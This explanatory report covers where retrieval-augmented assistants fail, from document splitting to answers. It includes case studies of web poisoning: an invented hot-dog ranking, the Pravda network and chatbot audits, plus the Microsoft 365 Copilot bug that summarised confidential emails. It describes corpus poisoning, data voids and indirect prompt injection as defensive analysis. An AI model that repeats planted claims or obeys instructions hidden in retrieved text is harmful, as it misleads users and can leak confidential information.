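# Retrieval-augmented generation: where quality and safety fail between source and answer

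## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where it can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design for question-answering software. A search step fetches passages, and a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, uses them to answer the question. Companies use RAG to build assistants that answer questions from staff handbooks, contracts and email, and search engines use it for the summaries above their links. The documents a system may search are called its corpus.

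RAG exists because training fixes what a model knows at a certain date. Documents keep changing after that date, and many, such as a client's files or a firm's internal rules, never enter the training data. An organisation could train the model further on its own documents, but this requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many vendors withhold. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that such training costs more as the data grow and damages abilities the model already had. With RAG, the organisation replaces a file in the corpus, and the next answer can draw on the new text.

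### From one search to many

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text-writing model of 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and trained the writer together with the part that turns a question into a search. For a question *x*, the system estimated the probability of an answer *y* as

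$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over the *k* best-matching passages *z*. Each passage contributes the probability of the answer given that passage, weighted by how well the passage matched the question.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether the system's knowledge came from its index by building a second index from an older copy of Wikipedia. They then asked about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the index from the matching year, the system correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, it named 12 and 4 per cent, respectively. An operator can therefore update such a system by replacing the index, without any training, but the system will draw on outdated information if the old index stays in place.

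Present systems seldom train the retriever and the language model together. Most take a model that is already trained and paste the passages into the text it reads. A larger change is that the model can now decide when to search. The designer of a fixed pipeline sets the order of the steps in advance, whereas an agent is a model that calls tools in a loop and chooses what to search for, how many queries to send and whether the results suffice (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026, *Is Grep All You Need?*). Agents built for long research tasks often run more than 20 searches for one question, according to *AgentIR* (2026). They still search an index that somebody prepared beforehand. Tang and colleagues found no agent that modifies its own corpus among the systems they examined.

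### From documents to index

In a hypothetical example, an employee asks the company's assistant, "I joined eight months ago. How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" Four documents in the company's storage are relevant.

| Document | What it contains | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, in force since January 2026 | 20 weeks after a year's service, 8 weeks before that | All staff |
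| Policy of 2022, now superseded | 12 weeks for everyone | Nobody, except as history |
| Memo to managers | Managers may add 4 weeks for people they want to keep | Managers |
| Email from an outside adviser, forwarded by a colleague in payroll | "Parental leave is 26 weeks", about a different firm | The colleague in payroll |

The right answer is eight weeks, with a link to the current policy.

Someone first has to decide which sources to include in the corpus. Administrators often connect a whole mailbox or shared drive at once, which brings in the forwarded email along with everything else. Its provenance, the record of where a passage came from, who wrote it and when, should show an outside author. But a forwarded message lists the colleague who forwarded it as the sender. If the software stores only that name, the email looks like an internal document, and the employee may read "26 weeks"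 in the answer.

Provenance checks cannot catch the 2022 policy, because it is genuine. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of records that AI agents can go on using after their revocation, notes that an organisation's own revoked rules pass every provenance check, and that catching them requires a separate check, when a record is read, that it is still valid. Some systems also index each file's stored history, and *ContextNest* (2026), which proposes controls on the documents that agents read, warns that superseded versions may then be retrieved alongside current ones.

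Next, the software splits each document into passages, often called chunks, usually of a few hundred words. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), large passages mix subjects and bury the main point, while small ones break up the meaning. For example, the current policy might be split between "Employees receive 20 weeks" and the next sentence, which limits employees in their first year of service to 8. If the search retrieves only the first passage, the system will answer "20 weeks", which quotes the policy exactly but is wrong for this employee.

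Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) traced many failures of this sort in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In one, the question was why the Philippines are prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage containing the reason because the country's name appeared only in an earlier passage, and this one used just "the country". Splitting text at the ends of sentences or sections helps, as does overlapping neighbouring passages, but neither guarantees that a rule and its exception stay in the same passage.

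### Finding the passages

The retriever selects candidate passages for a question by comparing either words or meanings. The usual keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. It does well on names, product codes and other exact strings but fails on paraphrase. If the 2022 policy uses the words "parental leave" and its replacement uses "time off for new parents", a keyword search for "parental leave" ranks the old policy first, and the employee reads the old figure of 12 weeks.

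To compare meanings, the software computes an embedding for every passage: a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, the software computes an embedding for it too and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding **q** and a passage with embedding **d**, each of *n* numbers,

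$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers and the question were at (3, 4), a passage from the old parental leave policy at (5, 12) would score 63/65, or about 0.97. A passage from the current policy at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and the canteen menu at (4, −3) would score 0. The old policy can rank above the current one because both are about parental leave and the formula does not account for which is in force. The same problem occurs with real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

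*Policy Central* (2026), a study of software that looks for contradictions in police manuals, found that two rules setting different minimums, 20 and 16 hours, were each other's nearest neighbours. When the newer document uses different language, the search may miss it. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security hole in the software library lodash is still open. The original warning matches the question almost word for word, but the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents.

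Which method works better depends on the task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with BM25, accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 44.0 to 31.8 per cent, but BM25 did better at checking claims about named people and places. Many systems therefore run both and merge the two lists of results, which is called hybrid search.

Only the *k* highest-ranked passages go on to the next stage. Engineers measure the loss with recall@k, the share of relevant passages that appear among the top *k*. If answering the employee's question requires both the 20-week rule and its exception, and the top five passages contain only one of them, recall@5 is 50 per cent.

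A second, slower model, the reranker, then reorders the candidates. It reads the question and a passage together, whereas an embedding represents each passage alone, before the question is asked. Because it is slower, the reranker sees only a short list and passes on a shorter one; Leung and colleagues retrieved eight passages per question and kept five. If the reranker ranks the passage with the eight-week rule sixth, the language model receives five passages about application forms and notice periods, and it tells the employee that the documents do not state the length of the leave, even though the system had retrieved the passage that does.

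### From passages to answer

The model's context is everything it reads before it answers: the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages. Anything in the context can appear in the answer. The memo to managers matches the question well, so the retriever will probably find it, and the system needs an authorisation check to determine whether this user may read this document. It matters whether the check runs during the search or on its results. Without a check, the employee reads, "Eight weeks, and your manager can add four if the company wants to keep you." This answer is accurate, but it discloses what the memo told managers. Leaving the memo out of the context protects it better than telling the model not to mention it.

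Titles and dates also matter because they let a model that receives both policies see which is newer. Without them, it has no basis for choosing among the three figures. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding the file name and passage number to the context helped a university's tutoring assistant extract the right information. The forwarded email poses a different danger because a model may obey instructions hidden in text that it should only read. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

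Even when the context contains only the right passages, the model can still get the answer wrong. It might add 8 to 20 and answer 28 weeks. Leung and colleagues recorded a similar error, in which a model added two figures from its passages and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million instead of the correct $30 million. Of the 272 errors they assigned to the writing stage, 178 were misreadings of the retrieved text and only 34 were outright inventions.

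Many systems attach a citation to each statement. Citation support means that the cited passage backs up the statement, and it can fail even when the statement is true. Suppose the assistant correctly writes "eight weeks" but links to the 2022 policy, which says twelve. The employee opens the link and applies for twelve.

The last stage, the fallback, handles searches that find nothing suitable. Suppose the employee then asks about leave for foster parents, on which the company has no written rule. The system should abstain, meaning decline to answer because the evidence is missing or too weak, and give the address of the personnel office. Barnett and colleagues list this case first among their seven failure points, because a system may answer a question related to its documents even when they do not contain the answer. In one example from Leung and colleagues, a model was asked how much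 money a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised none. The equivalent error here would be to tell the employee that foster parents get no leave, when the company has no written rule about it.

### Three kinds of harm

Most of these outcomes are false answers. The leaked memo is a disclosure, because a correct answer reaches the wrong person. When the eight-week rule is lost, the employee gets no answer when the system should have given one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the corresponding computer security terms, integrity, confidentiality and availability, although every failure in the parental-leave example can happen without an attacker.

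A test that counts only correct answers will score the leaked memo as a success. An employee can, in principle, check a false answer against the policy, but nobody can take back a disclosure. Users rarely complain about a needless "I don't know." Stricter permission filters and evidence requirements prevent some disclosures and false answers, but they also leave more questions unanswered.

### What a better model can repair

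A stronger model still cannot read a passage that is missing from its context, and it cannot have learned a private policy in training. Leung and colleagues sorted 832 wrong answers by the earliest faulty stage. They found that 239 arose in splitting the documents, 262 in retrieval, 59 in reranking and 272 in writing the answer. They then split the documents at sentence boundaries and let more passages through. With the same model, the share of correct answers rose from 73.3 to 82.8 per cent. The breakdown by stage is rough, because the automatic sorting agreed with human annotators in only 57.8 per cent of cases, but the rise in accuracy does not depend on that sorting. The model, Llama-3-8B, was also small and is now old.

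Larger models also gain from better retrieval. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which tests research agents on a fixed collection of documents, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5 rose from 55.9 to 70.1 per cent when a stronger retriever replaced BM25. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), which extends that test to other languages, found that giving agents the necessary documents raised accuracy by more than 55 percentage points even on the untranslated collection.

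However, there is good evidence that a capable agent can make up for poor ranking by searching again in other words. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) used only keyword search on the same test. By tuning BM25, searching deeper and letting the model page through the results, they raised gpt-5's score from 58.3 per cent (their own marking of the earlier run) to 74.6. The newer gpt-5.5 reached 83.1 per cent with the same setup, ahead of the published agents that used embedding search. *SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, also notes that stronger models on BrowseComp-Plus depend less on the choice of retriever.

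It does so only if the document is in the index and something in the first results looks unsatisfactory. The 2022 policy looks satisfactory because it answers the question in full. Bacellar measured the effect with security warnings. When a model used ordinary embedding search, its answers wrongly described vulnerabilities as unpatched in 39 per cent of the cases where a patch existed. When the system also looked up later documents about the same software, the same model made this error in 16 per cent of those cases.

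A better model may even increase the risk of disclosure, because an agent that searches more persistently is more likely to find a memo that is missing its access restriction. Xu and colleagues conclude that training a model to behave well cannot by itself prevent the planting of false documents, the manipulation of searches or the extraction of private text. In 42 of the 64 attack studies they survey, the attack begins with tampering with the corpus before any search takes place, but in only 4 of the 56 defence studies does the defence act mainly at that stage.

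## Choosing sources on the open web: the invented hot-dog champion and the Pravda network

When a chatbot searches the web, anyone can add a page to its corpus. In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily an invented fact on such a page could get into chatbots' answers.

Germain wrote an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which has little traffic. It ranked the contestants in a supposedly recent South Dakota competition that never took place, with Germain first. The others were a mix of real reporters who had agreed to appear and reporters he had made up, as he explains in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The page took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), a summary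 of his BBC article.

Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini reproduced the page almost word for word in its own app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the story. It may have assessed the page more accurately or found it later, but one trial isn't enough to tell which.

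Germain also invented some traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's summary described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

### Why one page was enough

The speed points to live search, because companies do not retrain their models overnight. The page had almost no competition, and its title closely matched the question. Gizmodo checked Google's statistics on searches for the subject and found little or no activity. Reranking could not help with only one candidate, and nothing else in the model's context contradicted the page.

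A subject like this is a data void, where poor pages rank high because few reliable ones exist. Germain only had to write a blog post, whereas an attacker targeting a corpus that already has good passages on the subject has to craft a text that outranks them.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain attributes this to the greater number of pages that repeated his claim by then: his own, a few blog posts and the BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make a system more likely to repeat it, at least if the system counts mentions without checking what they assert.

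Gizmodo questioned both systems again after the story had spread. Google now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When pressed, it described a "misinformation case" but neither named Germain nor linked to his page. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions. When asked for real data, it traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to it. Gizmodo took these changes as a sign that the companies had stepped in. The news coverage alone could also have changed the answers, since searches now returned articles explaining the hoax. If so, the systems would be just as vulnerable to another invented contest.

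Businesses use the same method for profit. Germain learned of it from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation. Gizmodo lists some of his examples. AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", and answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases from the clinics they recommended. Germain also cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind, where in about 44 per cent of cases ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. In an ordinary list of search results, the reader can see whose website the praise comes from, but a summary can leave that out.

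Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. In 2026 Google also extended its spam policy, the rules against pages that manipulate its search results, to cover AI answers. The policy is hard to enforce against self-ranking lists because they may contain nothing false. A firm may sincerely think its accounting software is the best, and its remarks about ten competitors may all be accurate. A filter would have had to establish that no hot-dog contest took place in South Dakota to catch Germain's page.

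### The Pravda network

The same weakness matters more when a state has an interest in the answer. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year.

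Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. One of the English-language sites has about 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network was writing for machines. The company tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

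Seven months later Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5 per cent.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Repetitions | None | Four sessions in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Scored as repeating a claim | Stated as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirmed as true |
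| Answers repeating a claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The wording of the questions accounts for part of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each story once neutrally, once as though it were true, and once as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the model's safeguards. When it asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained the ban, which never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers linked to the network. They also ran their test six weeks after NewsGuard's report, and publicity from the report may have added corrections to the search results.

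The results also differ because the two studies scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it passed on a rumour but advised caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. The results are much closer on whether an answer links to one of the network's sites, which takes the least judgement to score. NewsGuard found such links in 12 per cent of answers and Alyukov and colleagues in 8 per cent, even though two of NewsGuard's ten chatbots never show sources.

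The samples are similar in size, but the 416 answers are less varied because they are replies to the same 13 questions, asked 32 times each, and the chatbots mostly behaved the same way each time. All 34 links came from five of the questions. Rates also differed widely between products. Microsoft's Copilot linked to the network in 28 of its 104 answers, or 27 per cent, and xAI's Grok-2 in 6. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

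Users therefore can't tell from either headline figure how often one of these chatbots will mislead them. NewsGuard's figure is closer to a stress-test result, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot. The lower figure is based on very few questions.

### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard describes its results as "LLM grooming", the American Sunlight Project's term for flooding the web with a story so that language models will repeat it. The story can reach an answer through the model's training data or through live search.

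Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, chatbots would link to the network when answering all sorts of questions. Three of their questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these contained a link. The links appeared in answers about more obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They conclude that the chatbots cited the network because no reputable source had written about these claims.

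This is good evidence against a general corruption of the models. It is weaker evidence about the search route, where a flood of articles would also make planted pages reach answers only where good coverage is missing. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network does not seem to target data voids, since it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes some 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. A made-up event also creates its own void, because newspapers do not normally report that something failed to happen. For live search, then, the two explanations are compatible, because the flood gets the pages indexed and the lack of other coverage lets them reach the answer.

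The data-void account explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to the network. The claims may have come from other sources, or Gemini may have made up its answers. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out invention, but they think it unlikely because several chatbots confirmed the same claims.

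State-controlled media can also influence how models write about politics through their training data, as Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026. In newer tests described on solomonmg, a co-author's website, current models completed phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study had. Controlling live search does not remove this influence, but developers can filter the data before training. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data.

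### The audits of 2026

The largest audit so far supports the lower estimates. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports on nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions, which software generated from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers agreed with the propaganda even when the question came from a propaganda story, and the share was lower for ordinary news questions. In the abstract of the underlying study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions and obscuring how they chose them.

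A much smaller audit in October 2026 by the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, found the opposite because it covered only data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and the mainstream press had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 per cent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent of its 128.

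The models differed in how often they presented a claim as true when they repeated it. Claude did so in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated a claim and Mistral in 48 per cent, which is about 20 per cent of all Claude's answers and 34 per cent of Mistral's. Mistral was also asked eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, and never gave the same answer twice. In one run it answered yes, and in another it found no evidence.

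Greene and Shapiro's results are the better guide to what most people asking about the war will read. GDI's results show what happens when a question falls into a data void, so both can be right. How often real users ask such questions is unknown, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on chatbot use.

The results of two other audits fall in between. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another think tank, asked questions in several languages, varied their slant, and counted how often the answers cited sources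 attributed to the Russian state. The share rose from 11 per cent for neutral questions to 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for openly manipulative ones, The Insider reports. For questions about conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO, it was 28.5 per cent.

### What a system can check before it trusts a page

The most direct control is a list of sites to exclude. GDI tested a 191-entry list on Claude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. Listed sites appeared in the search results in 30 cases without the list and in one case with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not fall measurably, though the totals, 10 and 13 out of 34, were too small to show a difference. NewsGuard had predicted that blocking sites would not remove the story, because the network keeps adding domains and its material also appears at the original sources.

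Content from a listed outlet can also reach chatbots through intermediaries. The Insider reports that Grok cited posts on X by propagandists from the Russian broadcaster RT, whose own site is under EU sanctions. Reporters Without Borders found in September 2026 that chatbots were still serving content from sanctioned state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The choice of list also affects audits. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini does not cite Kremlin domains, while Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that researchers saw it cite pro-Russian propaganda from an EU-sanctioned outlet. An audit would miss citations to any outlet not on its list.

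A blocked site may be the right source for some questions. Someone who asks what the Russian defence ministry announced yesterday needs the announcement, attributed to the ministry. Whether a domain is on a blocklist is also a crude guide to the content of a particular page. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results that people have checked for Russian propaganda, includes a domain list among the methods it compares, but criticises labelling by source as a shortcut.

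The stricter alternative is to admit only approved publishers. This would have stopped Germain's page, but it would also shut out honest specialists with blogs, small-town newspapers and publishers too new to have been assessed. Even approved publishers may be unavailable to AI systems. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, points out that leading newspapers in the United States and other democracies are usually behind paywalls or block AI companies' software, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. The think tank wants AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower. But if the approved newspapers stay closed, an approved list can create its own data void.

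As a softer filter, a search engine can give more weight to pages with signs of authority, such as links from other sites or an established publisher. Search specialists told Germain that tricks which no longer fool ordinary search engines work on the new AI tools, so those tools seem to have lost some of this protection. Unreliable pages can also gain authority when trusted sites cite them. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to the Pravda network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes these links as content pollution. A system that trusts whatever Wikipedia cites would therefore trust some of the network's pages. Weighting by authority also puts correct but little-known pages at a disadvantage,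 which is a particular problem in a data void, where the one good page may be new.

A rule that two independent sources must agree would have blocked the hot-dog page's claim on its first day. To apply the rule, the software has to trace each report to its origin, because the Pravda network publishes the same claim on many sites that look separate. In one of its answers about Volnoye, Claude named two Russian outlets, Sputnik and TASS, and noted that both relied on the defence ministry and that it had found no independent confirmation. The rule would also reject true statements that have only one source, such as a newspaper's exclusive or a town council's notice that a bridge is closed.

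Dates would have helped with the hot dogs too, since a system could refuse to rely on a single day-old page, but that rule would make it useless for breaking news, where every page is new. Dates are more useful in the answer itself. The Russian announcement about Volnoye dated from 19 July, but some of Mistral's answers presented it as the position "as of August 2026", which made an old, unconfirmed claim look recently checked.

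Showing where an answer came from doesn't exclude any sources, so readers have to judge them for themselves. To do that, they need the answer to name the source in its text and say what kind of source it is. Alyukov and colleagues found links to the Pravda network in 34 answers. Only one answer identified the site as a known source of disinformation, and ten treated its claims as one side of "conflicting reports". A link alone is a weak safeguard because many people read only the summary. Tests of news assistants have also found that the linked page may not support the answer.

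Alyukov and colleagues also propose that search engines send the chatbot a warning when a query hits a data void. Search engines already show some users a warning banner for such queries, though inconsistently. With that warning, a chatbot asked about hot dogs could have replied that it had found only one page, written by the man the page named as champion.

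## Permissions and sensitivity labels: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails

A company that limits its assistant to its own files keeps planted web pages out, but it then has to control who can read which files. In January 2026, customers found that one such control had failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its chat window, Copilot Chat, uses an organisation's emails, documents and meetings to answer questions.

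Organisations mark sensitive files and emails with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential". An administrator can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that forbids Copilot from using anything with a certain label. Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders in organisations that had such a rule.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft acknowledged it on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TechInformed reports that, as of 20 February, Microsoft said it had addressed the cause and the fix had reached most affected systems. In the advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the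 two folders despite their labels. Other folders do not seem to have been affected.

Microsoft's fullest account is a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. Microsoft said that the user had written the emails in the desktop version of Outlook, and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. It conceded that Copilot should have excluded these emails, but said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". That is plausible for the access controls but generous to the DLP rules, which stayed in place but had no effect on two folders.

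The exposed text probably included more than the users' own words. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message presumably includes its whole thread, with what other people wrote. If an employee replies to a lawyer, the reply in Sent Items may quote the lawyer's letter. The employee had already received that letter, so Microsoft's claim about access still holds.

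Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations or emails the fault affected, or when it entered the software. Office 365 for IT Pros wanted a post-incident report to settle whether the fault had always been there or came with a later change. Microsoft introduced DLP rules for Copilot in November 2024, but the version for emails became generally available only in August and September 2025, according to a copy of its notice in itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels* (2025). If the fault dates from that release, the rule failed for four or five months before a customer reported it.

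### Open, process, answer

Headlines about the incident said that Copilot had read emails without permission, while Microsoft insisted that nobody had seen anything new. Both descriptions can be true because authorisation here involves three separate questions:

- May this user open the document?
- May the assistant process it?
- May its content appear in this answer?

The memo to managers about extra parental leave shows how the answers can differ. A manager is allowed to open it, but the company might still want no AI system to process it. Even if the company allows AI processing, the assistant should leave the memo's content out of an answer that the manager has asked it to post to the whole team.

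The users in the incident had permission to open their own emails, but the DLP rule prohibited Copilot from processing them. Copilot processed them anyway, and their content appeared in answers that should never have included it, although the only immediate reader was the person who had asked.

That can still do damage. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI tool will process the client's correspondence, and a summary breaks that promise even if only the lawyer reads it. The summary also creates another copy of confidential information. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, Microsoft stores prompts and answers in encrypted form, along with citations to the information used, and administrators can view them.

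Microsoft's description points to a fault in the ordinary software that should have removed the emails before they reached the model, so a model that followed instructions more reliably would not have fixed it. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction", which is fair as a general warning about language models but doesn't match the fault Microsoft described.

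Channel Agent, another Microsoft product, answers questions in group conversations in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. It checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it may summarise a file that some readers cannot open, according to Microsoft's documentation. The person asking sees a warning. Administrators can switch the agent off, but they cannot use a DLP rule to keep labelled files out of its summaries.

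### Old permissions and a better search

Microsoft says that Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it, so it can draw only on what that person could open without Copilot. This prevents it from answering one employee's question from another's private mailbox, provided that the search checks permissions correctly, which is harder in an index that several customers share. Copilot can also draw on files that a user can open only because someone granted access too widely or forgot to withdraw it.

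*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can open a document library because somebody gave a project group access three years earlier. The library contains highly confidential board papers. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, Copilot summarizes those papers.

Before Copilot, the same analyst would have had to know that the papers existed, browse to the right folder, or guess the words in them. Copilot also uses an index that finds passages by meaning, so a question about how the business is doing can retrieve a file called "BP_Q3_v7" even if the analyst wasn't looking for board papers. The permission was already wrong before Copilot, but the damage was limited because the file was hard to find.

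Vendors often reassure customers that Copilot shows people only what they can already see. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, agrees, but says this is exactly the problem, because access permissions may have drifted for a decade. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without DLP rules, Copilot processes every document the user can access, whatever its classification, so an intruder could use one compromised account to extract an organisation's most sensitive content.

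There is little measured evidence of how common oversharing is. Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails*, an article from a security vendor, estimates that 16 per cent of business-critical data is overshared and that an average of 802,000 files per organisation are at risk. Security vendors have a commercial reason to count generously, and both figures depend on somebody's judgement of which data are critical and how many readers are too many. A few very large organisations could also raise the average. Most importantly, neither figure measures how often Copilot answers from a file that the person asking should not have been able to open.

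An organisation can learn more by checking its own files. Microsoft says its data protection software, Purview, includes a weekly assessment of possible oversharing. Administrators can also set up a test account with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask Copilot about salaries or planned redundancies.

### The controls and their gaps

The most thorough remedy is to correct the permissions. Administrators can restrict a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, to one group, and according to Microsoft this overrides older permissions and shared links. They can also hide a site from Copilot without changing who can open it. Both measures suit the board's document library, but they help less with a confidential file saved in the wrong place, and neither covers a mailbox.

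The other controls apply to individual files and emails.

| Control | Effect on Copilot | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label alone | Copilot Chat displays the label beside the item | Copilot can still use the content |
| Encryption without the right to copy text | Copilot can link to the item but not summarise it | People cannot copy the text either; whoever encrypted the item keeps every right |
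| Double Key Encryption | Copilot cannot read the item | The organisation has to run its own key service |
| DLP rule for a label | Copilot leaves the content out of its answers | Unlabelled items, calendar invitations, older emails and uploaded files |
| Block on content analysis | Copilot stops working on the file in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Copilot Chat and Teams |

Labels cause misunderstandings because their names sound like prohibitions. As Bertram points out, a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. A label on a whole site is weaker still, because the files inside do not inherit it. Labelling the finance department's site as confidential, for example, does not label the documents in it.

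Encryption can stop Copilot from summarising documents that other people wrote. Microsoft separates the right to view an encrypted item from the right to copy text out of it, and Copilot can summarise the item only for a user who has both. But the person who applies the encryption always keeps both rights. The emails were the users' own messages, so encrypting them would not have prevented the incident. This left the DLP rule as the main barrier.

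At first, that rule also missed files stored outside Microsoft's cloud, because the service behind the Office programs used a file's cloud address to look up its label. A labelled file on a laptop had no such address, so the service found no label. As with the emails, the label was there and the rule was correct, but the software did not apply the rule to the labelled content. Microsoft changed the programs so that they pass on the label themselves, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, and by July 2026 Microsoft (2026) listed the extension to all storage locations as launched.

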